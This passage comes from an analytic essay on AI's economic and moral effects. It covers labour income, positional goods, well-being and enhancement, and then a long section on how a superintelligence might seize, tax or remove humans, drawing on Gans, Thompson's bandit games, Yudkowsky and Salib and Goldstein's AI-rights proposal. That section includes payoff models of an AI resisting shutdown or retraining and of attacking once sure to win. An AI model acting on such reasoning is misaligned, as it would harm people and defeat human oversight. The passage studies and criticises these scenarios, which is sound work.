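Workers as a group receive almost exactly what they would have anyway, because 45.2 percent of 132.4 is about 60. Owners of capital get the whole gain. But cognitive workers lose 31 percent of their income, partly through lower wages and partly because nearly 18 percent of them are unemployed. Wages in other occupations are a third higher than they would have been.

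A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would compensate the cognitive workers for their loss and leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead. Korinek and colleagues add that transfers of this size in response to technological change have no precedent.

The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and whether total labour income stays stable depends on how easily the economy can add capital. If the supply of capital responds a third as strongly to higher returns, output rises by only 21 percent, the labour share drops to 41 percent, and total labour income falls by about a sixth.

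The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, worked out a more general version. (He is not the Maxwell Tabarrok who wrote about horses.) Suppose output per person would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI and grows at a rate g with it. After ten years, workers as a group earn what they would have earned without AI if the labour share is:

break-even share = 60% × (1.02 / (1 + g))¹⁰

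Workers' share of income can fall over the decade to 45 percent if the economy grows 5 percent a year, and to 28 percent if it grows 10 percent a year. With 10 percent growth, workers end the decade with 22 percent more income than they started with, while owners' income grows almost fivefold.

Tabarrok also considered a case in which AI displaces three quarters of labour income and the labour share falls to 22.9 percent. With growth of 10 percent a year, a transfer of only 5.3 percent of GDP would restore workers to the income they would have had. He was surprised that such a small transfer could make up for such a severe fall in the share.

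Tabarrok acknowledged that a stable total can hide big losses in particular occupations. But in a follow-up, *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he argued that Korinek and colleagues overstate how hard the adjustment would be. Accountants retire, and young people train as nurses instead, so an occupation can shrink without forcing anyone to change careers. He admits that this helps much more over ten years than by 2030.

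He also gave examples of governments paying large sums in compensation, including the roughly 5 percent of GDP that Britain paid to slaveowners after abolition. That example is less reassuring than he suggests, because Britain compensated the owners, who had political influence, and not the people they had enslaved.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

An economy can double its output of cars but not its number of seafront plots. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch popularised the term "positional good" for a good whose value or availability to a person depends on how that person ranks against others. Examples include a place at the most sought-after school and a good lawyer, who helps less if the other side hires a better one.

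Suppose 100 households have equal incomes and spend the same fraction of them on land, so each holds 1 percent of it. Then 99 of them become a hundred times as rich, while the last becomes only twice as rich. If they all keep spending the same fraction on land, the last household's share is:

2 / (99 × 100 + 2) ≈ 0.02%

That is about a fiftieth of what it had, because the price of land has risen 99-fold while the household's budget for land has only doubled.

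The household can also buy twice as much of everything machines can make. Whether it is better off overall depends on how much land matters to it. In a standard model where people spend a fixed fraction s of their income on land, the household's well-being is multiplied by:

2^(1−s) × (1/50)^s

This is greater than 1 only if s is below about 15 percent. A household that spends a tenth of its income on land gains overall, but one that spends a fifth becomes worse off in absolute terms, not just relative to others, even though its income has doubled.

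The loss falls on people who rent. A household that owned its plot could stay there or sell it for 99 times the old price. The example also assumes that rich people want the same land as everyone else and spend as large a fraction of their income on it. Trammell and Patel expect very rich people to leave ordinary houses alone, in which case the effect would be much smaller for housing than for seafronts. (Competition for farmland could also raise food prices, as in Barnett's argument.)

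### Political influence

Political influence is partly positional too, because a donation or an advertising campaign counts for less when opponents spend more. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy with opinion polls. The views of people at the 90th percentile of income predicted the outcomes well. The views of average earners added almost nothing to the prediction once the researchers controlled for the views of richer people and interest groups.

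Critics replied that rich and middle-income people agreed on about nine proposals in ten, and that the richer side won only slightly more than half the time when they disagreed. This suggests less domination by the rich than the original result did. The data also cover people who were fairly well off in a country where most adults earned wages and could go on strike, so they are a poor guide to a society where a few owners receive nearly all the income.

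In his essay for Forethought, Trammell says the main reasons to care about a vanishing labour share, apart from the level of wages, include influence over the future and the importance of inheritance. He points out that even if labour kept 5 percent of income, or a few star entertainers earned nearly all the wages, most people would have little money with which to influence anything.

An equal vote gives some protection because its weight does not depend on income. But voters still need to know what they are deciding, and money can shape what they hear.

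### Income rank and well-being

Luttmer found in *Neighbors as Negatives* (2004) that among Americans with the same income, those whose neighbours earn more report being less happy. He used surveys that followed the same people over time and concluded that the pattern did not come from unhappy people choosing richer neighbourhoods. Dynan and Ravina, in *Increasing Income Inequality, External Habits, and Happiness*, described the effect as about the same size as the effect of a comparable change in a person's own income. If that were true everywhere, raising all incomes together would leave people about as happy as before.

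But rich neighbours can also help, for example by paying for better public services. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) reports that well-being tends to be greater where incomes close by are higher, but lower where incomes across the wider region are higher.

People might mind how many others are richer than they are, or how much richer those others are. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026), in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, tried to separate the two using survey answers from more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. If someone on $20,000 has two neighbours on $30,000 and $40,000, and each neighbour's income rises by $10,000, the gap widens but the person's rank stays the same. A model that simply counted richer and poorer people fitted the latest data best in 79 of the 88 countries where the researchers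 compared models.

Moving from the bottom to the top of a country's income distribution was associated with a rise of 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Unemployed people scored 0.58 points lower than otherwise similar full-time employees, which equals the effect of falling about 60 percentiles in the income distribution. Losing a job may therefore hurt more than falling behind, although being out of work might carry less shame if hardly anyone had a job.

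If people compare themselves only with other people, a superintelligence that outearned everyone would not change anyone's rank. People would be more likely to compare themselves with enhanced humans. If there were one enhanced person for every ordinary one, and every enhanced person earned more than every ordinary one, someone in the middle of the old distribution would drop from the 50th percentile to the 25th. At the estimated rate, that would lower their score by about 0.24 points, whether the enhanced people earned twice as much or a thousand times as much.

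The data are observational, so they do not show that a low rank causes unhappiness. The link also disappeared when the researchers adjusted household income for household size. The link was about 80 percent weaker in the countries with the most volunteering and helping than in those with the least, so the harm from a low rank may depend a good deal on how people treat each other.

The overall level of inequality seems to matter less. The LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026) describes a review by Nicolas Sommet and colleagues of 168 studies covering over 11 million people. The review found that, on average, living in a more unequal place had no effect on well-being or mental health. This is compatible with a rank effect, since a wider gap between two people does not change which of them is ahead. But people on low incomes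 had worse mental health where inequality was greater. Sommet recommends focusing on lifting people out of poverty.

The studies conflict on whether absolute gains still help once a country is rich. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found no clear effect of absolute income after accounting for rank. Hirsch expected relative income to matter more as countries grew richer, but *On relative income and life satisfaction* reports that across 101 countries, relative income matters less in rich countries and absolute income matters more. None of this research covers gaps as large as those in the most extreme forecasts.

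### When ordinary abilities stop being enough

Being unable to read was not a disability for a medieval farmer, but it puts an adult today at a serious disadvantage because banks, employers and hospitals expect people to read. The philosopher Allen Buchanan explored this kind of change in *Choosing who will be disabled* (1996). He used the term "dominant cooperative scheme" for the main institutions and practices through which people in a society work together. On his account, people are disabled when their abilities don't match the demands of the scheme, so a new scheme can disable people who have lost no ability.

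Buchanan compares this to choosing a card game. Small children can't join in if the family plays bridge, but they can play a simple matching game, which the adults get less out of. The children have an interest in being included, and the adults in playing the best game they can. Buchanan thinks both interests count and neither always wins. If inclusion always won, a society would have had to reject writing, because some of its members couldn't master it.

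Firms that rely on superintelligent systems might negotiate contracts in seconds, in terms no person can follow. A city might close its roads to human drivers because automated cars can travel faster and closer together without them. Someone with a good income could still buy the firms' products and ride in the cars, but could no longer negotiate the contracts or drive on those roads.

An AI assistant could make up for some of this, as a ramp does for someone in a wheelchair. It could read the contract and explain the important parts. But the person would depend on an assistant whose work they couldn't check, and would have little say in how the system developed.

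### Enhancements that go out of date

People might try to keep up by enhancing themselves, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) doubted in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* that they could stay ahead for long. He assumed that enhancements would improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so the best available today would look clunky after five years and embarrassing after ten.

People could replace an old drug or exoskeleton with a better one, but many enhancements allow only one attempt. Parents can choose or alter an embryo only once. A brain implant might work only if surgeons fit it while a child's brain is still adaptable, and surgery can leave scar tissue that rules out a later model.

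In such a world, people would be at their peak relative to others for only two or three years in their early twenties, instead of the present twenty or thirty years. They would have to work furiously in that time to prepare for decades of being outclassed. Some might end up worse off than if they had never been enhanced. Sparrow imagines a person who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet. If the manufacturer goes out of business and the implant stops working, that person can neither read nor go online.

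People would still feel pressure to enhance. Suppose an enhancement brings a benefit of 2 whatever others do, but the expense, surgery and later obsolescence amount to a loss of 3. Being ahead of others adds 4, and being behind subtracts 4. Someone who enhances alone gains 3 (2 − 3 + 4). If everyone else enhances, joining them means a loss of 1 and refusing means a loss of 4. Each person does better by enhancing in either case, so everyone enhances and loses 1.

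Sparrow concluded that people could reasonably support a ban on something they would each choose if it were legal. But if the benefit were 4 instead of 2, everyone would gain 1, and a ban would do harm. The case for a ban depends on how much an enhancement helps people apart from any advantage over others. A better memory or a longer healthy life could be worth a lot even to someone who always came last.

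Sparrow acknowledged that taxes could spread the wealth created by more capable people, but he doubted that this would make up for the loss of status. He also cited research in which Wilkinson and Pickett claimed that inequality harms everyone in a society. Sommet's review has since weakened that part of the argument. Sparrow accepted that slow progress would remove much of the problem, since people already cope with younger generations gradually overtaking them.

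A ban might be hard to enforce. McIntosh (2010), in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, compared enhancement to an arms race in which states and firms adopt each new technology because they fear a rival will do so first. He thought regulation would almost certainly fail. Sparrow's answer to such predictions is that governments already regulate the surgeons and pharmacists who would have to supply many enhancements. This is a good argument about local clinics, though it is weaker when applied to foreign armies.

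Competing with AI would be harder still, because a company can replace a model without operating on anyone.

### Enough, priority and equal standing

A former bookkeeper might have a comfortable flat, excellent medical care and twice the income she had before machines took over her work. But she would never be able to afford a home on the seafront, the enhanced people she meets would all earn more than she does, and she wouldn't understand the decisions that shape her town. Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is unjust.

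Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is whether everyone has enough. Suppose ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and only forty units exist. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people can save those eight. Frankfurt sets "enough" above subsistence, at the point where people can reasonably be content without more money. On his view, if the bookkeeper has enough, she has no complaint about how much others have.

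But how much is enough can depend on what other people have. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but a day labourer of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. If renting a flat or seeing a doctor came to require an expensive AI assistant, the bookkeeper could fall below Frankfurt's threshold even as her income rose.

Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* contains the levelling-down objection, the best-known argument against the view that inequality is bad in itself. If some people are blind and others can see, blinding the sighted would make them more equal. Anyone who holds the view must accept that this would be an improvement in one way, although it would help nobody. The objection counts against destroying machines merely because they make other people rich. Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin reply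 that an outcome can be better in one respect and still much worse overall.

The levelling-down objection is weaker when goods are positional. If the richest bidders for land lost some of their money, the price would fall and the bookkeeper could afford a bigger plot. Sparrow's ban would not be levelling down either if he is right that it would benefit even the people who wanted to enhance themselves.

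Parfit suggested that many people who think they care about equality really want to give priority to people who are badly off. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Parfit compared the badly off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

Suppose, as an example of priority, that the moral value of a person's well-being is its square root. One more unit of well-being then adds about ten times as much moral value for someone at 100 as for someone at 10,000. Priority therefore gives a reason to transfer resources from a very rich owner to the bookkeeper even if she already has enough, whereas Frankfurt's view gives none. But people who were still poor would have a stronger claim than she would.

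Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that equality should mean a society in which nobody dominates or looks down on anyone else. She imagined a government letter telling untalented citizens that others place little value on what they can produce, so the more productive will share their wealth with them. The letter would be insulting even if the payment were generous. A payment from the owners of machines to people they regarded as useless would be open to the same objection.

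Anderson's view allows large differences in income as long as rich people can't turn their money into power over others. It would require that the bookkeeper be able to challenge a machine owner's decision in court, vote on what happens to her town, and refuse an offer without losing her livelihood. If she couldn't do these things, she would still have a complaint even if her income doubled again.

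This kind of equality does not require equal ability. A brilliant lawyer and a slow learner already have one vote each. But a large enough gap could leave the bookkeeper with equal rights she couldn't use, such as the right to speak at a meeting where she can't follow the discussion.

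## How the strong treat the weak when no law can bind them

The bookkeeper's rights protect her only as long as courts can enforce them against the people and machines she deals with. A superintelligence might be able to ignore a court order. It could then resort to predation, taking her land or savings by force, fraud or threat instead of paying for them. Economists have long studied what strong parties, usually bandits, warlords and kings, do when nobody can stop them. Several have now applied the same reasoning to AI.

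### An economy run by strength

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described the simplest case in *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007). In their model, everyone can take whatever a weaker person holds, whereas economists usually assume that people trade what they own. Taking uses up no resources, and the weak can't gang up on the strong. The strongest person therefore picks whatever they want, the second strongest picks from what remains, and so on down to the weakest.

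Suppose there are ten loaves and three people. The strongest can eat five, the next strongest four, and the weakest five. If they eat in order of strength, they get five, four and one. The weakest person eats only because the other two are full. If the strongest had a use for all ten loaves, the others would get nothing.

This outcome is efficient in the narrow sense that nobody could gain without someone else losing, but it can still waste a lot of value. *The Market and the Jungle* (Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli, 2026) compares a version of the jungle with a market in which courts enforce payment. If people have the same occupations in both, the market produces at least as much total value. Suppose a strong person values a house at 10 and a weaker person values it at 100. In the market, the weaker person can buy it for 50, leaving the buyer 50 better off and the seller 40 better off.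 In the jungle, the strong person keeps the house because nobody can enforce payment.

Carbajal and colleagues also let people choose their occupations. The market still does better in total than the jungle if it offers every occupation the jungle does and nobody can influence prices. People might prefer the jungle if they can't do some kinds of work in the market or if someone has manipulated its prices.

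These results give little reason to expect restraint from a superintelligence. In the model, people choose an occupation before chance decides how strong they will be, so each has reason to worry about ending up weak. A superintelligence would already know that it was the strongest. That the market produces more in total would not matter to it if it could get more for itself by force.

### Why a superintelligence might avoid seeking power

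The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, added an AI to the jungle, using Bostrom's example of a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it is stronger than every human and can turn any additional resource into more paperclips, it takes everything. With present methods it could use metal and machinery but not wheat fields, though research could enable it to make paperclips from a wider range of materials.

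The AI begins with no power and has to build it up, robbing the weakest people first and using what it takes to overpower stronger ones. Suppose each person holds 10 units of resources. If overpowering each person uses up 6 units, the AI gains 4 each time and can eventually overpower even the strongest. If it uses up 12, the AI loses 2 each time and has no reason to continue. Since the AI starts with nothing, it also needs a first victim it can rob without using any resources.

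Gans then argued that an AI able to gain power this way might choose not to. He assumed that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals. To gain power, the paperclip AI would have to switch on a second AI whose goal was to accumulate power. The second AI would soon become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its resources, so the paperclip AI would make no paperclips. It would have the same trouble controlling its creation as people have controlling AI. If it understood this, it would leave the power-seeking AI switched off, build only harmless research assistants, and get its materials by trade.

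Gans acknowledged that this argument could fail in two ways. A superintelligence might be better than people at giving its creations the goals it intends. Or it might improve itself while keeping its original goal, without creating a separate agent. Either seems quite possible for a system far more capable than its designers. The argument also covers only the AIs that the paperclip AI would build. A government looking for a military advantage could build a power-seeking AI itself.

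Even if the argument holds, Gans's conclusion that the paperclip AI can't make humans worse off is too strong. He reasons that it would get all its resources through voluntary trade. But voluntary trade can harm people outside the deal, as when a tenant farmer loses a field to a higher bidder.

### Thompson's four games

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and is strong enough to control anything it creates. The AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson works through four games in which people have progressively less power.

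In the first game, people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI gains most by stealing and getting away with it, less by buying the zinc, and least by stealing and being punished. It steals only if the threat of punishment isn't credible. If a theft costs people 50 and they can recover the zinc and punish the AI at a cost of 10, they will, so the AI buys the zinc. If doing so costs 60, they are better off accepting the loss, so the AI steals.

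People may therefore tolerate small thefts, just as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would take too many resources. The game has only a single theft, so it doesn't capture the possibility that an AI could take a great deal over time in amounts each too small to be worth punishing.

In the second game, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control neighbouring areas. If it takes everything, people move to a rival that takes less, and they stay away. The AI can avoid this by "skimming", or taking little enough that people prefer to stay. It does so if:

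δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

- S is what the AI gets in one period by taking everything.
- T is what it gets in every period if it takes only part.
- s is what it gets in each later period after it has once taken everything.
- δ, the discount factor, is the value to the AI today of receiving one unit in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient AI has a high one.

The right-hand side is the extra gain from taking everything now. The left-hand side is the resulting loss in the next period, discounted to today. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI gains 60 now and loses 90 in the next period, so it holds back only if its discount factor is at least 60/90, or about 0.67.

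| Discount factor | Value of taking 40 in every period | Value of taking 100 once and 10 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 |
| 0.67 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 |

In the third game, people have nowhere to go because one AI dominates all the others or the AIs cooperate. Thompson borrowed his answer from the economist Mancur Olson, who asked in 1993 why people might prefer a permanent tyrant to passing bandits. A passing bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. One who settles down and keeps other thieves out will collect a share of every future harvest, so he has a reason to leave people enough seed and enough incentive to plant it. Olson's example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, who taxed his subjects heavily but defeated a large army of roving bandits. Carbajal and colleagues cite research finding that armed groups in eastern Congo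 set up systems of taxation and protection, and that some forms of armed rule left households better off.

The condition for restraint is the same as before, except that s is now low because people who have lost everything stop producing much. Thompson calls such an AI a "rational autocrat". He suggests it might even bind itself to a fixed tax schedule, because people who trusted the schedule would produce more.

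A settled bandit can still leave people very poor. Suppose people would produce 100 if nobody taxed them, and each percentage point of tax reduces their output by 1. At a tax rate of 90 percent, they produce 10 and the bandit gets 9. The bandit does best at 50 percent, where people produce 50, hand over 25 and keep 25, a quarter of what they would have had without the tax. If people worked just as hard at any tax rate that left them enough to live on, the bandit could take everything else.

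Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education as far as these raised output, and would avoid cruelty that lowered it.

### How patient a superintelligence would be

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up, so most of its existence always lies ahead. He therefore warns against proposals to make AI safer by having it care only about the short term. Such a system might be less inclined to seek power or resist being shut down, but if it became powerful anyway, it would have no reason to leave anything for later.

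But a long life does not guarantee patience. Even an immortal investor prefers money now to money later if it can invest the money in the meantime. A discount factor of 0.67 corresponds to a return of 50 percent per period. If the AI could double its resources every year by building more machines, a unit of zinc next year would be worth half as much to it as one today, and in Thompson's game it would take everything immediately. At a return of 45 percent, the growth rate in Hanson's model, the discount factor would be 0.69, just enough for restraint. The AI would have more reason to hold back if human output were also growing quickly.

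An insecure ruler also has less reason to wait for future taxes. If a rival had a 40 percent chance of replacing the AI in each period, the AI's effective discount factor would be at most 0.6, however long it might otherwise live. Rivals therefore have two opposite effects, since they give people somewhere to flee but also make the local AI less certain of collecting next year's taxes.

### Payment in advance

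In Thompson's last game, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have competing claims to the same people. It therefore has no future tax income to protect by holding back. But it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet, so people can produce only what they need for themselves and offer to produce more if the AI pays first.

Suppose buying the zinc is worth 50 to the AI and the best alternative use of its time is worth 40. The AI pays in advance if the purchase is still worth at least 40 after discounting for the wait, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.8. Otherwise it ignores people, who stay poor but keep what they have. Thompson adapted this game from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa, and considers it the bleakest of the four situations.

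This protection is fragile. The game ends once people deliver the zinc, but in reality nothing would stop the AI from taking its payment back unless people had already consumed it. In the game, the AI also can't force anyone to work, but a system strong enough to take whatever it wanted could presumably threaten to hurt people who refused to mine. Even people who produce only for themselves need land, which such a system could also take.

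Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is short-sighted. He finds this fairly reassuring, since any one of the three could fail to hold. But the first two might well occur together, because an AI that no government can punish may also be strong enough to have no rivals.

### When people are in the way

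All the protections in the last three games depend on the AI wanting something that people produce. Suppose that the AI could instead use people's land and energy to earn 50 a period for itself, while taxing them still brings in 40. If it takes everything in the first period, its later income is now 50 instead of 10. With s at 50, the condition for restraint becomes:

δ × 50 ≥ 60

No discount factor satisfies this, because δ can't be more than 1. Whatever the other numbers are, patience can produce restraint only if T is larger than s, meaning that the AI gains more from taxing people than it would from the resources they use if they were gone. Thompson's model assumes that T is larger.

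If this is not so, a patient AI is more dangerous than an impatient one. For an impatient AI with a discount factor of 0.5, removing people is worth 150 and taxing them is worth 80. For a patient AI with a discount factor of 0.9, the figures are 550 and 400, so the advantage of removing people grows from 70 to 150. The other protections fail too. If people fled, the AI would get the land it wanted, and if they refused to produce a surplus, it would lose little that it cared about.

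Thompson's answer, in a footnote, relies on comparative advantage. A superintelligence might leave mining to people because its processing power would be more valuable for designing nanomachines or solving interstellar engineering problems. But comparative advantage did not save farm horses, and it doesn't show that people's work would be worth more to the AI than their land.

The comparison would probably get worse for people over time. Better technology would let the AI do more with each hectare and unit of energy, which would raise s. The same technology could also make people more productive, but only if the AI had a reason to give them better tools and still needed what they made.

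Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people only as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to find a way if the harm were greater. But it is hard to see what they could offer a system that doesn't rely on anything they provide.

### The price of a little sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes the hope that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because one planet is such a small part of the solar system. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he imagines superintelligences surrounding the Sun with a shell that collects its light. Leaving a gap so that sunlight could reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of that light. He compares the superintelligences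 to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who does not give $77 to everyone who wants it, even though $77 is about the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune.

Yudkowsky thinks that buying the sunlight would not work either. He compares it to trying to get $77 from Arnault by selling him a cookie. Even if the cookie were worth $77 to Arnault, he could buy one elsewhere for far less. The energy figures support this part of his argument, since the sunlight that reaches Earth carries almost nine thousand times as much energy as humanity uses. People would have to offer something that the superintelligences valued more than what the superintelligences could do with all that energy.

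The argument about gifts is less general than it may look. Arnault turns down strangers, but his family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame, because they cared about the cathedral. An AI that cared about people even slightly could easily afford the gap in the shell. Yudkowsky's conclusion, as readers quote it in the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, concerns superintelligences that "don't care about you". A low price makes a great difference if the AI cares a little, but none if it doesn't care at all. (Whether it would have a moral duty to hold back is a separate matter.)

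The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and other colleagues, objects more generally in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that negotiation relies on a balance of power. This is true in each of Thompson's games, where people get better terms than total confiscation because they can still punish the AI, leave, or stop working. If they could do none of these things, or the AI didn't mind if they did, they would have nothing to bargain with.

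Bengio and colleagues would rather avoid the need to bargain. They propose developing AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. Such AI could also check the proposed actions of other AI systems. This would remove the danger from systems built this way, but not from powerful agents that others build and leave unchecked.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

People might get better terms by making arrangements while they still have power. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for one such arrangement, in which the law would let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. Their argument is about human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

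At present an AI system is its developer's property. If its goals match the developer's by only 40 percent, the developer has good reason to replace it with one that matches by 80 percent. A capable system that expects this has good reason to resist, and the police and the army would then side with the developer. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with illustrative payoffs, in which an attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it:

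| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 in peace. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects the worst that people can do to it.

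A simple right not to be deleted might change this, but only for some payoffs. In one version, people exploit the AI's work but have to treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI obeys, because rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But if the two sides had only 3,999 to divide instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI more than the 1,000 it gets by rebelling and still keep more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. People also give something up by honouring any such right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep doing so.

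People and AI could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But they could make ordinary deals that benefit both sides, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 from each deal, so after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, more than it could have got from a surprise attack.

This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say including it would generally just require more deals, but for a sufficiently impatient party no number of deals would be enough. With a discount factor of δ from one deal to the next, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a week, each side would have to discount the future by no more than about 3 percent a year. With one a day, the limit would be about 24 percent. Salib and Goldstein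 expect billions of deals, which would easily meet the requirement, but trade has to be large compared with what an attacker could seize.

Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking first, so peace requires each side to believe that the other prefers to trade. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights before AI systems become dangerous. People could exploit weak systems, so choosing to pay them would be a costly and therefore believable sign of peaceful intentions.

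They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded with each other for centuries have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence about people, but it is much weaker evidence about trade with a vastly stronger partner, because the two sides in these cases had similar abilities and each could hurt the other.

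### Objections to rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the proposal has the same weakness as Thompson's argument if people are worth less to the AI than the resources they use. Their argument, like Smith's, requires the AI to be short of something people can do without. An AI short of computer chips may pay people to maintain its servers, but one short of energy would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that a more powerful AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps by developing fusion reactors.

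The rights also make no difference to an AI that can already defeat humanity with little loss. Salib and Goldstein use an example in which a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI instead had a 95 percent chance of winning and a war would destroy only 2 percent, it could expect about 93 percent from fighting, and people could keep at most about 7 percent in a peaceful settlement. Peace is still possible, but its terms depend on the balance of power, as Bengio and colleagues would expect.

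Rights could help an AI become strong enough to defeat people. It could save its earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence, and attack once it was sure to win. People would then lose a worse war than the one they had postponed and might have won. Salib and Goldstein would therefore combine rights with duties. The law could forbid AI systems from investing in weapons or improving themselves without human oversight, and require them to report how they use their computing power. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems rights to reproduce, to improve themselves or to keep their activities private. They also suggest that people prepare to respond to an attack by destroying things the AI would value, such as the factories that make advanced chips.

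These duties would help only while people could enforce them. A fine deters an AI that still needs the legal system to protect its property, but not one that will soon be able to do without that protection. The rules would matter most when they were hardest to enforce, and regulators might not recognise when that time had come.

AI systems might also doubt that the rights would last. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that people might grant rights too early and be unable to withdraw them, and reply that people would readily override them after a serious attack. That is reassuring for people, but much less so for an AI that has kept its contracts and could lose everything because a different AI attacked. The law would have to distinguish AIs that attacked from those that did not, even during a panic.

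The proposal could also worsen people's economic disadvantage by removing a legal obstacle to AI systems holding most capital, which Kulveit predicts they eventually will. Gans mentions proposals to bar AI systems from owning property and thinks such a ban might be self-enforcing, because the systems could gain more from the protection of property rights than from getting around those rights. Without a ban, a system that reinvested nearly all its earnings might never have a reason to attack anyone but could still legally outbid people for land.

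## Whether the strong owe protection to the weak

Thompson's patient autocrat leaves people enough to live on because they produce more that way, and it would stop if they became useless to it. A moral duty to protect people would still apply then. In *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, Livingston and Risse (2019) ask what humans and superintelligent machines would owe each other. The state and the people who own the machines might also have a duty to protect people.

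A state makes and enforces the property rules that determine who gets food. If its police evict a tenant farmer so that a data-centre company can use the field, the state has taken part in the eviction and can't treat the farmer's hunger as a private misfortune. The state can also make others contribute to the farmer's support, as long as it is stronger than they are.

The owners have the means to help, and they may have a special reason to do so if their machines took the work. But an owner who gives away much of the income falls behind owners who reinvest it, so this help may last only if taxes require all owners to contribute.

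An AI system can have duties only if it can understand a moral reason and act on it. A tractor can't do this, so it does no wrong to the horse it replaces. If AI systems can't do this either, any duty falls on the people who build and run them.

An argument that excuses one of these parties from protecting the weak may not excuse the others. A superintelligence might claim that rules between equals don't bind it because it is so far above people. Its owner can't say the same, because the owner is an ordinary human living under the same laws as everyone else.

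### Justice as an arrangement between rough equals

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that rules of justice, by which he mostly meant rules of property, exist because they are useful, and are useful only under certain conditions. Nobody would bother to own things if everything were as plentiful as air, or need contracts and fences if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves. The conditions that make these rules useful, which philosophers call the circumstances of justice, include moderate scarcity, limited generosity and a rough equality of power.

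To show why equality matters, Hume imagined creatures who live among us and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice. They could own nothing against our will, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us.

A superintelligence could put humans in the position of these creatures. On Hume's account, an AI that took a family's farm would then commit no injustice, though it might be cruel. The family could ask for the farm back but would have no right to demand it.

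Hume's own examples give the strong reason to hesitate before using this argument. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans had "tempted" them to imagine themselves in this position, and that they had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He also observed that men everywhere have the bodily force to keep women in servitude, but that women are commonly able to break up the men's alliance and share in the rights of society. Strong groups can overestimate their superiority, and weak groups can have influence that a comparison of strength misses. Neither point would help the weak much against a system that really was superior in every relevant way.

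Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, read Hume more charitably. She pointed out that children have rights under laws they don't make. She took Hume to mean that the weak can't depend on rules that serve the strong, though the strong may still extend those rules to them. On this reading, Hume describes a danger without excusing anyone. Adults have extra reasons to protect children, because children will grow up and adults usually love them. People with severe permanent disabilities are a closer parallel, since the law protects their property even if nobody expects anything from them in return.

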